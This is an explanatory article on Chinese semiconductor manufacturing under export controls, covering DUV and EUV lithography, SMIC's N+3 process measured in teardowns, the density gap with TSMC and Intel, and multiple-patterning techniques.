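# Chinese chipmaking under export controls: the generation gap, deep ultraviolet lithography and advanced packaging

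## Chips, process nodes and the machines that print them

Export controls led by the United States keep China's chipmakers from buying the most precise machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and none may go to China. Chinese factories still make advanced chips by pushing older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, well past their ordinary limits. They also make up for weaker chips by joining several in one package. The most important product here is the AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models. How many good accelerators China can make, and at what cost, depends on details of how a factory turns silicon into chips.

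### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The factory builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time, repeating much the same sequence of steps for each layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), on ASML's website, describes this sequence.

First a machine deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a material that changes chemically when light hits it. The next step is lithography. A scanner shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for this layer, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. The scanner prints one small area, moves the wafer a little and prints the next. In the most common kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas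 soluble, so the factory can bake the wafer and wash those areas away. The wash, called developing, leaves a stencil of resist on top of the film. In the next step, etching, reactive gases or chemical baths remove the film wherever the stencil is open. For some layers the factory also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Then it strips off the remaining resist and deposits the next film.

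An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. ASML's *How microchips are made* gives 100 layers as the upper end. Every pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), because one slightly misplaced line can ruin a whole chip. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay".

After the last layer, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, the single pieces of silicon that become chips. A wafer can hold thousands of small dies or only a few dozen large ones, and AI accelerators are at the large end. The factory tests the dies, and the share that work is called the yield. Working dies go into packages, where each sits between a metal heat spreader and a substrate, a small baseboard whose wiring connects the die to the rest of the computer. Li said getting from design to production takes more than three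 months, and ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, puts the time to turn a wafer into finished chips at up to six months. A factory that changes its recipe therefore waits a long time to see the full result, which makes it harder to learn a new process by trial and error.

### Transistors, fins, gates and metal

The lowest layers of a chip form its transistors, which are tiny switches. Current runs through a channel of silicon from one electrode (the source) to another (the drain), and a third electrode, the gate, turns the flow on or off. In older chips the channel lay flat with the gate on top, and it leaked more current as transistors shrank. Chipmakers therefore stood the channel on edge as a thin ridge, called a fin, and draped the gate over it. The gate then acts on the channel from three sides instead of one, as EEJournal explained. Intel introduced its first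 process with fins in 2011. The newest designs put the gate on all four sides.

More than a dozen layers of metal wiring sit above the transistors and link billions of them into circuits. The wires closest to the transistors are the finest, and those higher up are wider and easier to print. The fins, the gates and the lowest metal layers are the hardest to print, and they are where a factory without EUV is at the greatest disadvantage.

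### What a node name means

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm look like measurements, and node names used to be measurements. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces how that ended. For decades, the length of a transistor's gate was about equal to the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal line to the same point on the next, or roughly the width of a single line. Their shared value gave the node its name. Each generation cut both dimensions by about 30 percent, which reduced a transistor's area to about half (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

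In the mid-1990s, the node number stopped matching the gate length. Chipmakers shrank gates faster than everything else, so transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates nearly stopped shrinking, but the industry kept lowering the node number as other changes, such as fins, improved transistors. Intel's 22 nm process had gates 26 nm long, a half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide. At the 7 nm node, gates are about 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

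The label is still useful as shorthand. A smaller number from the same manufacturer normally means more transistors in the same space, and the 7 nm node packs about 100 million of them into a square millimetre. The label is less useful for comparing manufacturers, because each company names its own processes. Pitches are better for that. An industry roadmap that Moore cited gives the 5 nm node a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. Multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy, about 1,700 square nanometres. This estimate leaves out speed and cost, and Michael Mayberry, Intel's chief technology officer at the time, argued in the same article that no single number can capture how good a node is.

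### Dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV

A metal pitch of 36 nm means lines about 18 nm wide with gaps of about 18 nm between them. Whether a machine can print that in one go is a question of optics, and ASML's report gives the formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light it uses. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers everything else engineers can improve in the optics and the process. Finer patterns need a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a smaller k₁.

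The DUV machines that matter for advanced chips use 193 nm light from an argon-fluoride laser. A dry machine has only air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps the aperture from exceeding 1. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes the solution the company developed in 2003, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer that raises the aperture to as much as 1.35. DUV machines that use this method are called immersion scanners, and they can print features of 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. With an aperture of 1 and the same k₁, the limit would be about 51 nm.

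An immersion scanner cannot print the 18 nm metal lines of the 5 nm node in a single exposure, because the narrowest lines it can print are about twice that width. A factory can print them with the same machine only by multiple patterning, which builds up one layer's pattern in several steps. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. An EUV machine therefore resolves 13 nm even with an aperture of 0.33, much smaller than an immersion scanner's, and the newest model, with an aperture of 0.55, resolves 8 nm, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

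Such short wavelengths call for a very different machine. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and the glass of a lens, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, each with more than 100 layers of material and polished to less than an atom's thickness. Making the light is no easier. A generator shoots out droplets of molten tin about 25 microns wide. One laser pulse flattens a droplet and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and this happens 50,000 times a second. ASML shipped the first sample machines in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung were not making advanced chips with EUV until 2019, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

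| | Dry DUV | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 248 or 193 nm | 193 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | below 1 | up to 1.35 | 0.33 or 0.55 |
| Finest features in one exposure | about 80 nm (248 nm light) or 65 nm (193 nm light) | 38 nm | 13 nm or 8 nm |
| Main use | simpler layers on all kinds of chip | finer layers; with multiple patterning, chips down to about 7 nm | the most intricate layers at 7 nm and below |
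| Established makers | ASML, Nikon, Canon | ASML, Nikon | ASML |

Factories use EUV machines for the most intricate layers of a chip and DUV machines for the rest. For the simplest layers, ASML's *DUV lithography systems* recommends dry DUV machines, which cost less to buy and maintain. Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly* noted that most patterning steps use DUV even on a 3 nm chip, and in 2025 ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV scanners and 48 EUV machines. A Chinese factory without EUV can therefore print most of an advanced chip the same way other factories do, and has trouble only with the finest layers. Losing immersion scanners as well would be far worse, because no advanced chip is made without them.

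Very few companies can supply either type. ASML had 98.7 percent of the market for immersion scanners in 2024 and Nikon of Japan had the rest, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Nikon sells an immersion scanner with the same 1.35 aperture as ASML's, so basic optics don't explain the gap. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun producing immersion scanners. Its source expected the machine to need more testing and put it far behind ASML's.

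### The companies

In much of the chip industry, different companies design and manufacture the chips. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI computing, designs chips but has no factories. It relies on foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and mainly on the largest foundry, TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC began production at the 7 nm node in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

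Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group, is China's closest equivalent to Nvidia. Its design arm, HiSilicon, develops the Ascend AI accelerators. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and now depends on SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest and most advanced foundry. SMIC makes 7 nm chips for Huawei and other Chinese designers. Hua Hong is China's other large foundry.

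China's SMIC and Hua Hong are among the world's ten largest foundries. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) shows SMIC closing in on Samsung of South Korea. Focus Taiwan put Samsung's share at 5.9 percent, third-placed SMIC's at 5.4 percent and sixth-placed Hua Hong's at 2.3 percent. These figures are a poor guide to who can make an AI accelerator, because the core business of both Chinese companies is in mature nodes of 28 nm and above, as the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong pointed out in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). That business includes the power-management and interface chips that AI systems also need in large numbers.

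CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory that feeds data to a processor. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) was founded in 2002 to build Chinese lithography machines and has sold mostly simple ones. Some of its staff have moved to Aishengna.

### The reasoning behind the controls

The case for export controls rests on this same supply chain. What an AI developer can do depends heavily on computing power, which depends on advanced chips because smaller transistors do more calculations per watt and per square millimetre of silicon. Making those chips requires a few kinds of tool that Chinese companies cannot yet match. The firms that make these tools are concentrated in three countries: ASML in the Netherlands, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. If those three governments act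 together, they can hold back a whole industry by withholding a few products. Lithography is the tightest chokepoint. A former US Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that to build cutting-edge chips at scale, "you simply need EUV machines".

The controls cover manufacturing tools, memory and finished chips, mainly AI accelerators such as Nvidia's. The tools include lithography machines and advanced equipment for deposition, etching and measurement. The rules restrict both processors and tools to stop Chinese companies from either buying Nvidia's processors or equipping factories to make their own. They also restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly, because a fast processor is idle much of the time without fast memory.

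Some steps in this reasoning are firmer than others. The official's words "at scale" are important because SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV. Lacking EUV first raises a factory's costs and limits its volume, and prevents it from making chips at all only at smaller nodes. A country with many weaker chips can also, in principle, match the total computing power of one with fewer strong chips, provided it has enough factory capacity, memory and electricity.

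## How many generations behind China is, by different measures

A common estimate puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind American ones, but "generation" can mean a process node, a product line such as Nvidia's successive AI chips, or loosely two or three years. Estimates also differ in whether they compare finished chips or factories. Since 2024, published estimates of the gap have ranged from one year to more than ten.

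### Who makes the claim and what they count

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder. In June 2025 People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, asked him about the US crackdown on Huawei's Ascend chips. "Our single chips still lag behind the U.S. by a generation," Ren replied, in the translation that Tom's Hardware carried. He added that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. Semafor's *Huawei chips ‘one generation behind’ US, CEO says* (2025) reported the gap as at least a generation.

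Ren was comparing one AI processor with another, so he was counting product generations, which don't correspond to process nodes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one product generation after the H100, but TSMC makes both on versions of its 5 nm process. Even counted in products, one generation seems to understate Huawei's lag. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek rated the Ascend 910C at 60 percent of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), and by mid-2025 Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell.

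US officials have measured the gap in months or years. In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said China was three to six months behind. The White House then explained that Sacks meant AI models and that Chinese AI chips trailed by one to two years, TrendForce reported. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, so the estimate for chips is close to Ren's.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given two very different answers. He called China "nanoseconds behind" while arguing that American companies should compete there (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the US needs to 'go compete'*). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disputed this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. By December 2025, Huang was describing Nvidia as "generations ahead" in AI chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia stands to gain from selling in China, and Huang gave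 no measurement with either remark.

People who study factories usually give larger figures. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. It quoted Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, who said Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* also found a gap of five years and two generations by comparing dates of first production, although the Taiwanese official it covered put the gap at ten years.

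Some other estimates are lower than these, and some are higher. The Tokyo firm TechanaLye compared the processors in Huawei phones from 2021 and 2024 and concluded that China was approaching a level three years behind TSMC, according to KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows*. TrendForce's *Huawei’s AI Ambition Set Back* (2024) relayed a report that Huawei's AI chips were three generations behind Nvidia's. The founder of a Chinese equipment maker gave the largest estimate, five generations, in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chip Sector Is Five Generations Behind the World*.

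Measurements of actual chips are a better guide. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) contains the most detailed public set. STEEL is the new teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and its first public report covers the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC.

### From N+1 to N+3

After 14 nm, SMIC's internal process names switch from nanometre labels to N+1, N+2 and N+3, as SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng explained in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). Xie argued that performance matters more than the label and put Chinese logic chips at the level of 7 nm and 5 nm. The teardowns support the 7 nm figure better than the 5 nm one.

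In 2020 SMIC was about to start its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, while TSMC was preparing for 5 nm. N+1 chips were shipping by 2022. N+2 appeared publicly in September 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights examined that chip in *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, and moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

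N+3 was a real advance over N+2. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the two chips block by block and found that the mid-sized processor cores, whose design had barely changed, shrank by about 22 percent, while blocks of cache, the fast memory on the chip itself, shrank by about 18 percent. Huawei used the saved space for an extra core, more graphics units and larger caches, so the die stayed about the same size.

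Before Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, it and Apple were the first two customers for TSMC's 5 nm process. Huawei's 2025 processor uses a less dense process than its 2020 one.

### How the laboratory measured N+3

The laboratory cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a sample and can show details smaller than a nanometre. It cut both across the fins and across the gates, because each direction shows different features. As a control, it did the same to MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for phones that cost about $100. TSMC makes the G99 on N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV, while the Kirin 9030 comes from the same class of process without EUV.

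Cell height and gate pitch matter most for density. Chip designers assemble circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks placed side by side in rows. All cells in a row have the same height, and their width is a whole number of gate pitches, so a shorter cell or a tighter gate pitch fits more transistors into the same area. STEEL Team and colleagues measured a gate pitch of 57 nm on both chips. Cells were 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm on N6.

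SMIC used several layout tricks to get there. Each transistor has only two fins, which saves space but reduces the current it can supply. A single narrow gap isolates neighbouring cells, where older processes needed a double one. TSMC does both on N6 too. Unlike TSMC on N6, SMIC also shortens the cell by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of off to one side.

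The fins on N+3 are also taller and narrower than those on N6, with a height-to-width ratio of about 9.5 compared with 7.8. Fins of that shape give the gate better control, so SMIC isn't behind TSMC's older process by every measure. The laboratory treats the absolute numbers as approximate because they come from a handful of cuts through features only a few nanometres wide.

### The density formula

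To turn the dimensions into a density, the laboratory used a formula known as the Bohr metric. It averages two common cells. One is a NAND gate, a simple logic circuit with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has about 32. The NAND gate gets a weight of 60 percent and the flip-flop 40 percent:

density = 0.6 × (4 / area of NAND gate) + 0.4 × (32 / area of flip-flop)

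If the NAND gate is 3 gate pitches wide and the flip-flop 19, the formula reproduces the published figures for both chips. On N+3 the NAND gate covers 3 × 57 nm × 228 nm, or about 0.0390 square micrometres, and the flip-flop covers 19 × 57 nm × 228 nm, or about 0.247. One transistor per square micrometre equals one million per square millimetre, so:

0.6 × (4 / 0.0390) + 0.4 × (32 / 0.247) ≈ 61.6 + 51.8 ≈ 113.4 million transistors per mm²

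With N6's cell height of 240 nm, the same calculation gives 107.7 million. The gate pitches are equal, so SMIC's 5 percent lead comes from its cells being 12 nm shorter. That difference is small for measurements from a few slices, so it is safer to call the two processes equally dense.

The table applies the formula to three existing processes and to two others, N+4 and N+5, that STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could develop without EUV. SMIC has announced neither N+4 nor N+5.

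| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | 92.8 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

The laboratory estimates that the projected N+4 would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. That makes TSMC's 5 nm about 22 percent denser than N+3, and SMIC needs another full step to match a process that Huawei was using in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reached a similar result six months earlier, with measurements of the Kirin 9030 that showed a refined 7 nm-class process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The two firms are direct competitors and examined the chip separately, which makes their agreement more convincing.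 A week after *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class, a looser claim that is not about density.

The gap is wider against the newest processes. N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the densest cells of 18A, Intel's most advanced process, so those cells fit about 60 percent more transistors into the same area. TSMC is further ahead. The laboratory calculated a theoretical density of 460 million for an AMD chip that stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, an average of about 230 million per layer, which is twice N+3's density. A new node traditionally doubled density, so by this measure SMIC is about one generation behind TSMC's best and less than one behind Intel's.

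That count understates SMIC's lag because recent nodes no longer double density. TSMC took three named nodes, 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, to achieve the density gain that one generation used to bring. The formula also leaves out cache and wiring, even though wiring limits how many transistors a designer can use.

### Why a tighter metal pitch is not a better process

SMIC seems to be ahead of Intel on one measurement, the pitch of the lowest layer of metal wiring, called M0. This pitch is 32.5 nm on SMIC's N+3 process and 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A.

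M0 wires are short and connect transistors inside a single cell. Density depends on the size of the whole cell, which SMIC's finer wires have not shrunk much. N+3's M0 pitch is 32.5 nm, 19 percent tighter than N6's pitch of about 40 nm, but its cell is only 5 percent shorter. The N6 cell is about six M0 pitches high (6 × 40 = 240 nm), and the N+3 cell is about seven (7 × 32.5 ≈ 228 nm). SMIC has used most of the space it gained to add one more wire, which makes the cell easier to connect. On M2, the first layer that carries signals between cells, N+3 is no finer than N6.

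Intel doesn't need such a tight pitch. Chips normally carry both power and signals in the wiring above the transistors, but 18A brings power in from the back of the wafer and leaves the front for signals. Intel can therefore space the front wires further apart and still make a denser chip. The process supports a pitch of 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, but Intel chose the looser one for Panther Lake. 18A transistors also have gates on all four sides, while SMIC still uses fins.

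SMIC's fine pitch also makes its chips harder and more expensive to manufacture. The laboratory's images suggest that SMIC uses multiple patterning that divides each printed line into four, while N6 divides it only into two on the layers the laboratory measured. The extra steps add masks and leave less room for overlay error. Shilov (2026) concluded in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* that N+3 can match the density of N6 but not the performance or efficiency of modern nodes.

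### Performance per watt

Huawei's chips are furthest behind in efficiency. The Kirin 9030 Pro's prime core, its fastest, draws 4.5 watts. Apple's efficiency core, a small core for light work, draws 1 watt and is 20 percent faster on integer tasks, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. That makes Apple's core about 5.4 times as efficient on these tasks (1.2 × 4.5).

This comparison overstates the difference between the factories. Power rises faster than speed when a core runs near its limit, so a large core at full speed always looks inefficient beside a small one. A fairer comparison is with the performance core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process. It draws about the same power as Huawei's 2025 core, 4.5 watts, but is 57 percent faster. Part of that lead comes from design, since Apple's core does 35 percent more work per clock cycle. The rest comes from a clock that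 runs about 16 percent faster at the same power (1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16).

Chip design and manufacturing process are hard to separate completely, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for a wider core. Huawei's core does about as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design, which the laboratory considers a real achievement. But Apple's M5 does 60 percent more per cycle than Huawei's core and is 2.7 times as fast overall, which is a much larger gap than design alone would produce.

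After the move to N+3, the smallest cores were 45 percent more efficient on integer work than those in the Kirin 9020, but the mid-sized ones were 7 percent less efficient. Neither type could hold its rated top speed in tests, which suggests problems with heat, power or stability.

The gap is smaller for whole chips than for single cores. The laboratory put the Kirin 9030 Pro about level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Its graphics processor beat Apple's 2022 A16 in one test, but the best current phone chips were about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

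### Huawei's stacked chip of 2026

Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out in September 2026 and seems to narrow the gap by stacking two dies. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the upper die does the computing and uses N+3, while the lower one uses the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. If the teardown is right, SMIC's best process in late 2026 is still the one it had a year earlier.

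Huawei reports that density rose from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the Kirin 9050 Pro, but these figures aren't comparable with the ones analysts use for TSMC. Under the Bohr metric, the Kirin 9030 Pro has a density of only 113.4 million. This undermines the comparison in 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026), a Chinese news report that puts the new chip's density close to that of TSMC's first 3 nm process. Huawei also counts the transistors in both of the new chip's layers but the area of only one. The two dies are the same size, about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Counting the area of both reduces 238 million to 119 million, which is below the 155 million Huawei reports for the older chip. The lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to Downing (2026),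 *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

The efficiency gains are better supported. The Chinese reviewers Geekerwan found that the processor cores use over 30 percent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same clock speed, without a new manufacturing process and with little change to the core design, according to 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, down from four.

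Bernstein's three-year figure matches some test results better than others. In Geekerwan's tests, the new Kirin scored 8,159 using all its cores, compared with 7,784 for Apple's A17 Pro from 2023. On a single core, the Kirin scored 1,813 and the A17 Pro 2,725. The test software was not yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, and the report put the Kirin's true performance 10 to 15 percent higher, but its single-core score would still be well below that of Apple's chip from three years earlier.

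### The gap by yardstick

| Yardstick | China's position | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density | N+3: 113 million per mm² | Intel 18A: about 180 million; TSMC 3 nm and 2 nm: about 230 million on average | about one traditional generation or less |
| Node name | 7 nm class | TSMC 2 nm | three generations |
| First production, 7 nm class | 2022 (N+1) or 2023 (N+2) | TSMC: 2018 | four to five years |
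| First production, 5 nm class | none by December 2026 | TSMC: 2020 | six years and growing |
| Whole phone chip | Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026 | Apple A17 Pro, 2023 | about three years |
| Efficiency of the fastest core | Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025 | Apple M1, 2020: 57 percent faster at similar power | more than five years |
| Node of Nvidia's AI chips | 7 nm class | Blackwell: 5 nm class; its successor, Rubin: 3 nm | one to two generations |

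"One to two generations" is a fair description of the AI chip gap in the last row, even though SMIC is three nodes behind TSMC. The AI chip gap is smaller because Nvidia doesn't use TSMC's newest process. Phone chips usually move to a new node first, and large AI chips follow later.

Hutcheson's steady two-generation gap, however, no longer matches what the factories make. In 2023 SMIC was making 7 nm chips and TSMC was making 3 nm chips, a gap of two nodes. TSMC has since moved to 2 nm, while SMIC's N+3 is still a 7 nm-class process, though it is better than N+2.

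For AI, efficiency and density probably matter more than the node name. An accelerator made on N+2 would have about two thirds as many transistors per square millimetre as one made on TSMC's 5 nm process, so Huawei would need about 50% more silicon to build the same circuits.

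## How older lithography prints finer lines

SMIC's scanners cannot print lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) much below 80 nm, but the finest wires on its N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC achieves this with multiple patterning. It also uses cell layouts that fit more transistors between the same lines. Intel had already used these methods for its 10 nm process, which was also made without EUV.

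### The limit for a single exposure

For a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the smallest feature in the Rayleigh criterion is the width of one line, or half the pitch. In a single exposure k₁ cannot go below 0.25, so the limit for an immersion scanner is:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA = 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 35.7 nm

The smallest possible pitch is twice that, about 71.5 nm.

The minimum of 0.25 comes from how light forms an image. Closely spaced lines on a mask split the light into several beams that leave at different angles, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. One beam alone lights the wafer evenly, so at least two have to pass through the lens and overlap on the wafer to produce bright and dark stripes. On the same scale as the aperture, neighbouring beams are λ / pitch apart, and the lens accepts a range of 2 × NA. Two beams fit only if the pitch is at least λ / (2 × NA), which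 is 71.5 nm. At that pitch, the scanner has to light the mask at a slant so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge.

Factories use pitches somewhat above the 71.5 nm limit. Illumination tuned for that limit works for one pitch in one direction, but a real layer also has wider spacings and line ends. Contrast is also weak near the limit, so a slight error in focus or dose can merge two lines or break one. ASML rates its immersion scanners at 38 nm, which corresponds to a pitch of 76 nm and a k₁ of about 0.27. Production usually uses a pitch nearer 80 nm, where k₁ is 0.28.

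The limit applies to the distance between the centers of neighboring lines, not to the width of each line. A factory can print lines 80 nm apart and then trim each one to 20 nm, which leaves 60 nm of empty space between them. Multiple patterning puts more lines into that space.

### Exposing a layer twice

The most direct method, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), uses two masks. Design software assigns neighbouring lines to different masks, so each mask prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm to produce a finished pattern with a pitch of 40 nm. The factory covers the layer with a hard mask, a thin film that withstands etching better than resist does. It prints the lines from the first mask, etches them into the hard mask and strips the resist. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the lines from the second mask between the first set and etches those into the same hard mask. A final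 etch copies the combined pattern into the material below.

Some layouts cannot be split between two masks. If three features are all too close to one another, two of them would have to share a mask. The designer then has to move one of the features, or the factory has to add a third mask.

Overlay is usually the bigger problem. If the lines and gaps are all 20 nm wide and the scanner places mask B 3 nm too far to one side, the gaps alternate between 23 and 17 nm. Errors also add up when the scanner aligns each mask to the layer beneath. If each alignment has a typical error of 2 nm, the typical error between the two masks is about 2.8 nm (√2 × 2), because the errors are independent. If both masks are off by 2 nm in opposite directions, they are misaligned with each other by 4 nm.

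### Doubling lines with spacers

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one exposure to place the lines. The factory prints a set of temporary lines and uses a film to double their number:

1. Print the temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trim them to a width of 20 nm.
2. Deposit a film 20 nm thick over everything. It covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
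3. Etch straight down until the film has gone from the tops and the floor. The film on the sides is much thicker in that direction, so a strip remains on each side of every mandrel. These strips are the spacers.
4. Remove the mandrels with a chemical that leaves the spacers standing.
5. Use the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer beneath.

Every mandrel leaves two spacers, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. The centres of the two spacers are one mandrel width plus one film thickness apart, or 20 + 20 = 40 nm. No second exposure can shift half the lines sideways, and factories can control film thickness much more tightly than overlay. Mandrel width now matters more, because mandrels that come out 2 nm too wide make the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm.

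Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the film steps. The first spacers become the mandrels for a second film, so each original mandrel produces four lines. A mandrel pitch of 128 nm gives a pitch of 64 nm for the first spacers and 32 nm for the final lines. Any immersion scanner can easily print a pitch of 128 nm, so the films are the difficult part. If the mandrels are 48 nm wide and both films are 16 nm thick, every line and gap is 16 nm wide. If both films are 1 nm too thick, the lines grow to 17 nm and the gaps become 12, 14 or 17 nm.

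| Method | Line pitch from an 80 nm exposure | Exposures to place the lines | What keeps the gaps even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | mask and optics |
| LELE | 40 nm | 2 | overlay between the exposures |
| SADP | 40 nm | 1 | mandrel width, one film |
| SAQP | 20 nm | 1 | mandrel width, two films |

In principle, an immersion scanner with SAQP could print plain parallel lines much finer than any on N+3. But a working circuit also needs other features, which are harder to print.

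### Cutting the lines

The two spacers beside each mandrel form long, unbroken lines that join around its ends into a loop. A circuit needs short, separate pieces, so the factory makes at least one more exposure with a cut mask, whose openings mark where to remove material. LELE can print separate pieces directly, but near the resolution limit their ends come out rounded and too far apart, so tight layers made with LELE often need cut masks too.

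A cut has to remove part of one line without touching the lines next to it. The safest place for its edges is the middle of the gap on either side. With equal lines and gaps, that leaves an error margin of a quarter of the pitch, or 10 nm at a pitch of 40 nm and 8 nm at a pitch of 32 nm. Errors in overlay and in the size of the opening both have to fit within this margin, and uneven films reduce it. In the SAQP example, the narrowest gap is 12 nm, so a cut edge in the middle is 6 nm from the nearest line.

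The single-exposure limit also applies to the cuts, because the scanner cannot print openings that are too close together from one mask. A dense layer may therefore need several cut masks, even if its lines need only one exposure. Vias, the small vertical connections between layers, may also need several masks, because spacers cannot multiply them the way they multiply lines. Each extra mask has its own alignment error, which makes it harder to line up every via with the right wires above and below.

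### N+3 layer by layer

STEEL Team and colleagues worked out how SMIC patterned N+3 from the pitches in the finished chip and from small, regular differences between lines. SADP needs mandrels at twice a layer's final pitch, so a quick check is to double that pitch. If the result is below 71.5 nm, the scanner cannot print the mandrels and the layer needs SAQP. In the table, M0 is the lowest metal layer and M13 the highest. The methods for the gates and M3 follow from this check, while the laboratory identified the methods for the fins and the three lowest metal layers.

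| Layer | Pitch | Twice the pitch | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 nm | 64 nm | SAQP |
| Gates | 57 nm | 114 nm | double patterning |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 65 nm | SAQP |
| M1 | 38 nm | 76 nm | SADP |
| M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | SADP |
| M3 | 44 nm | 88 nm | double patterning |
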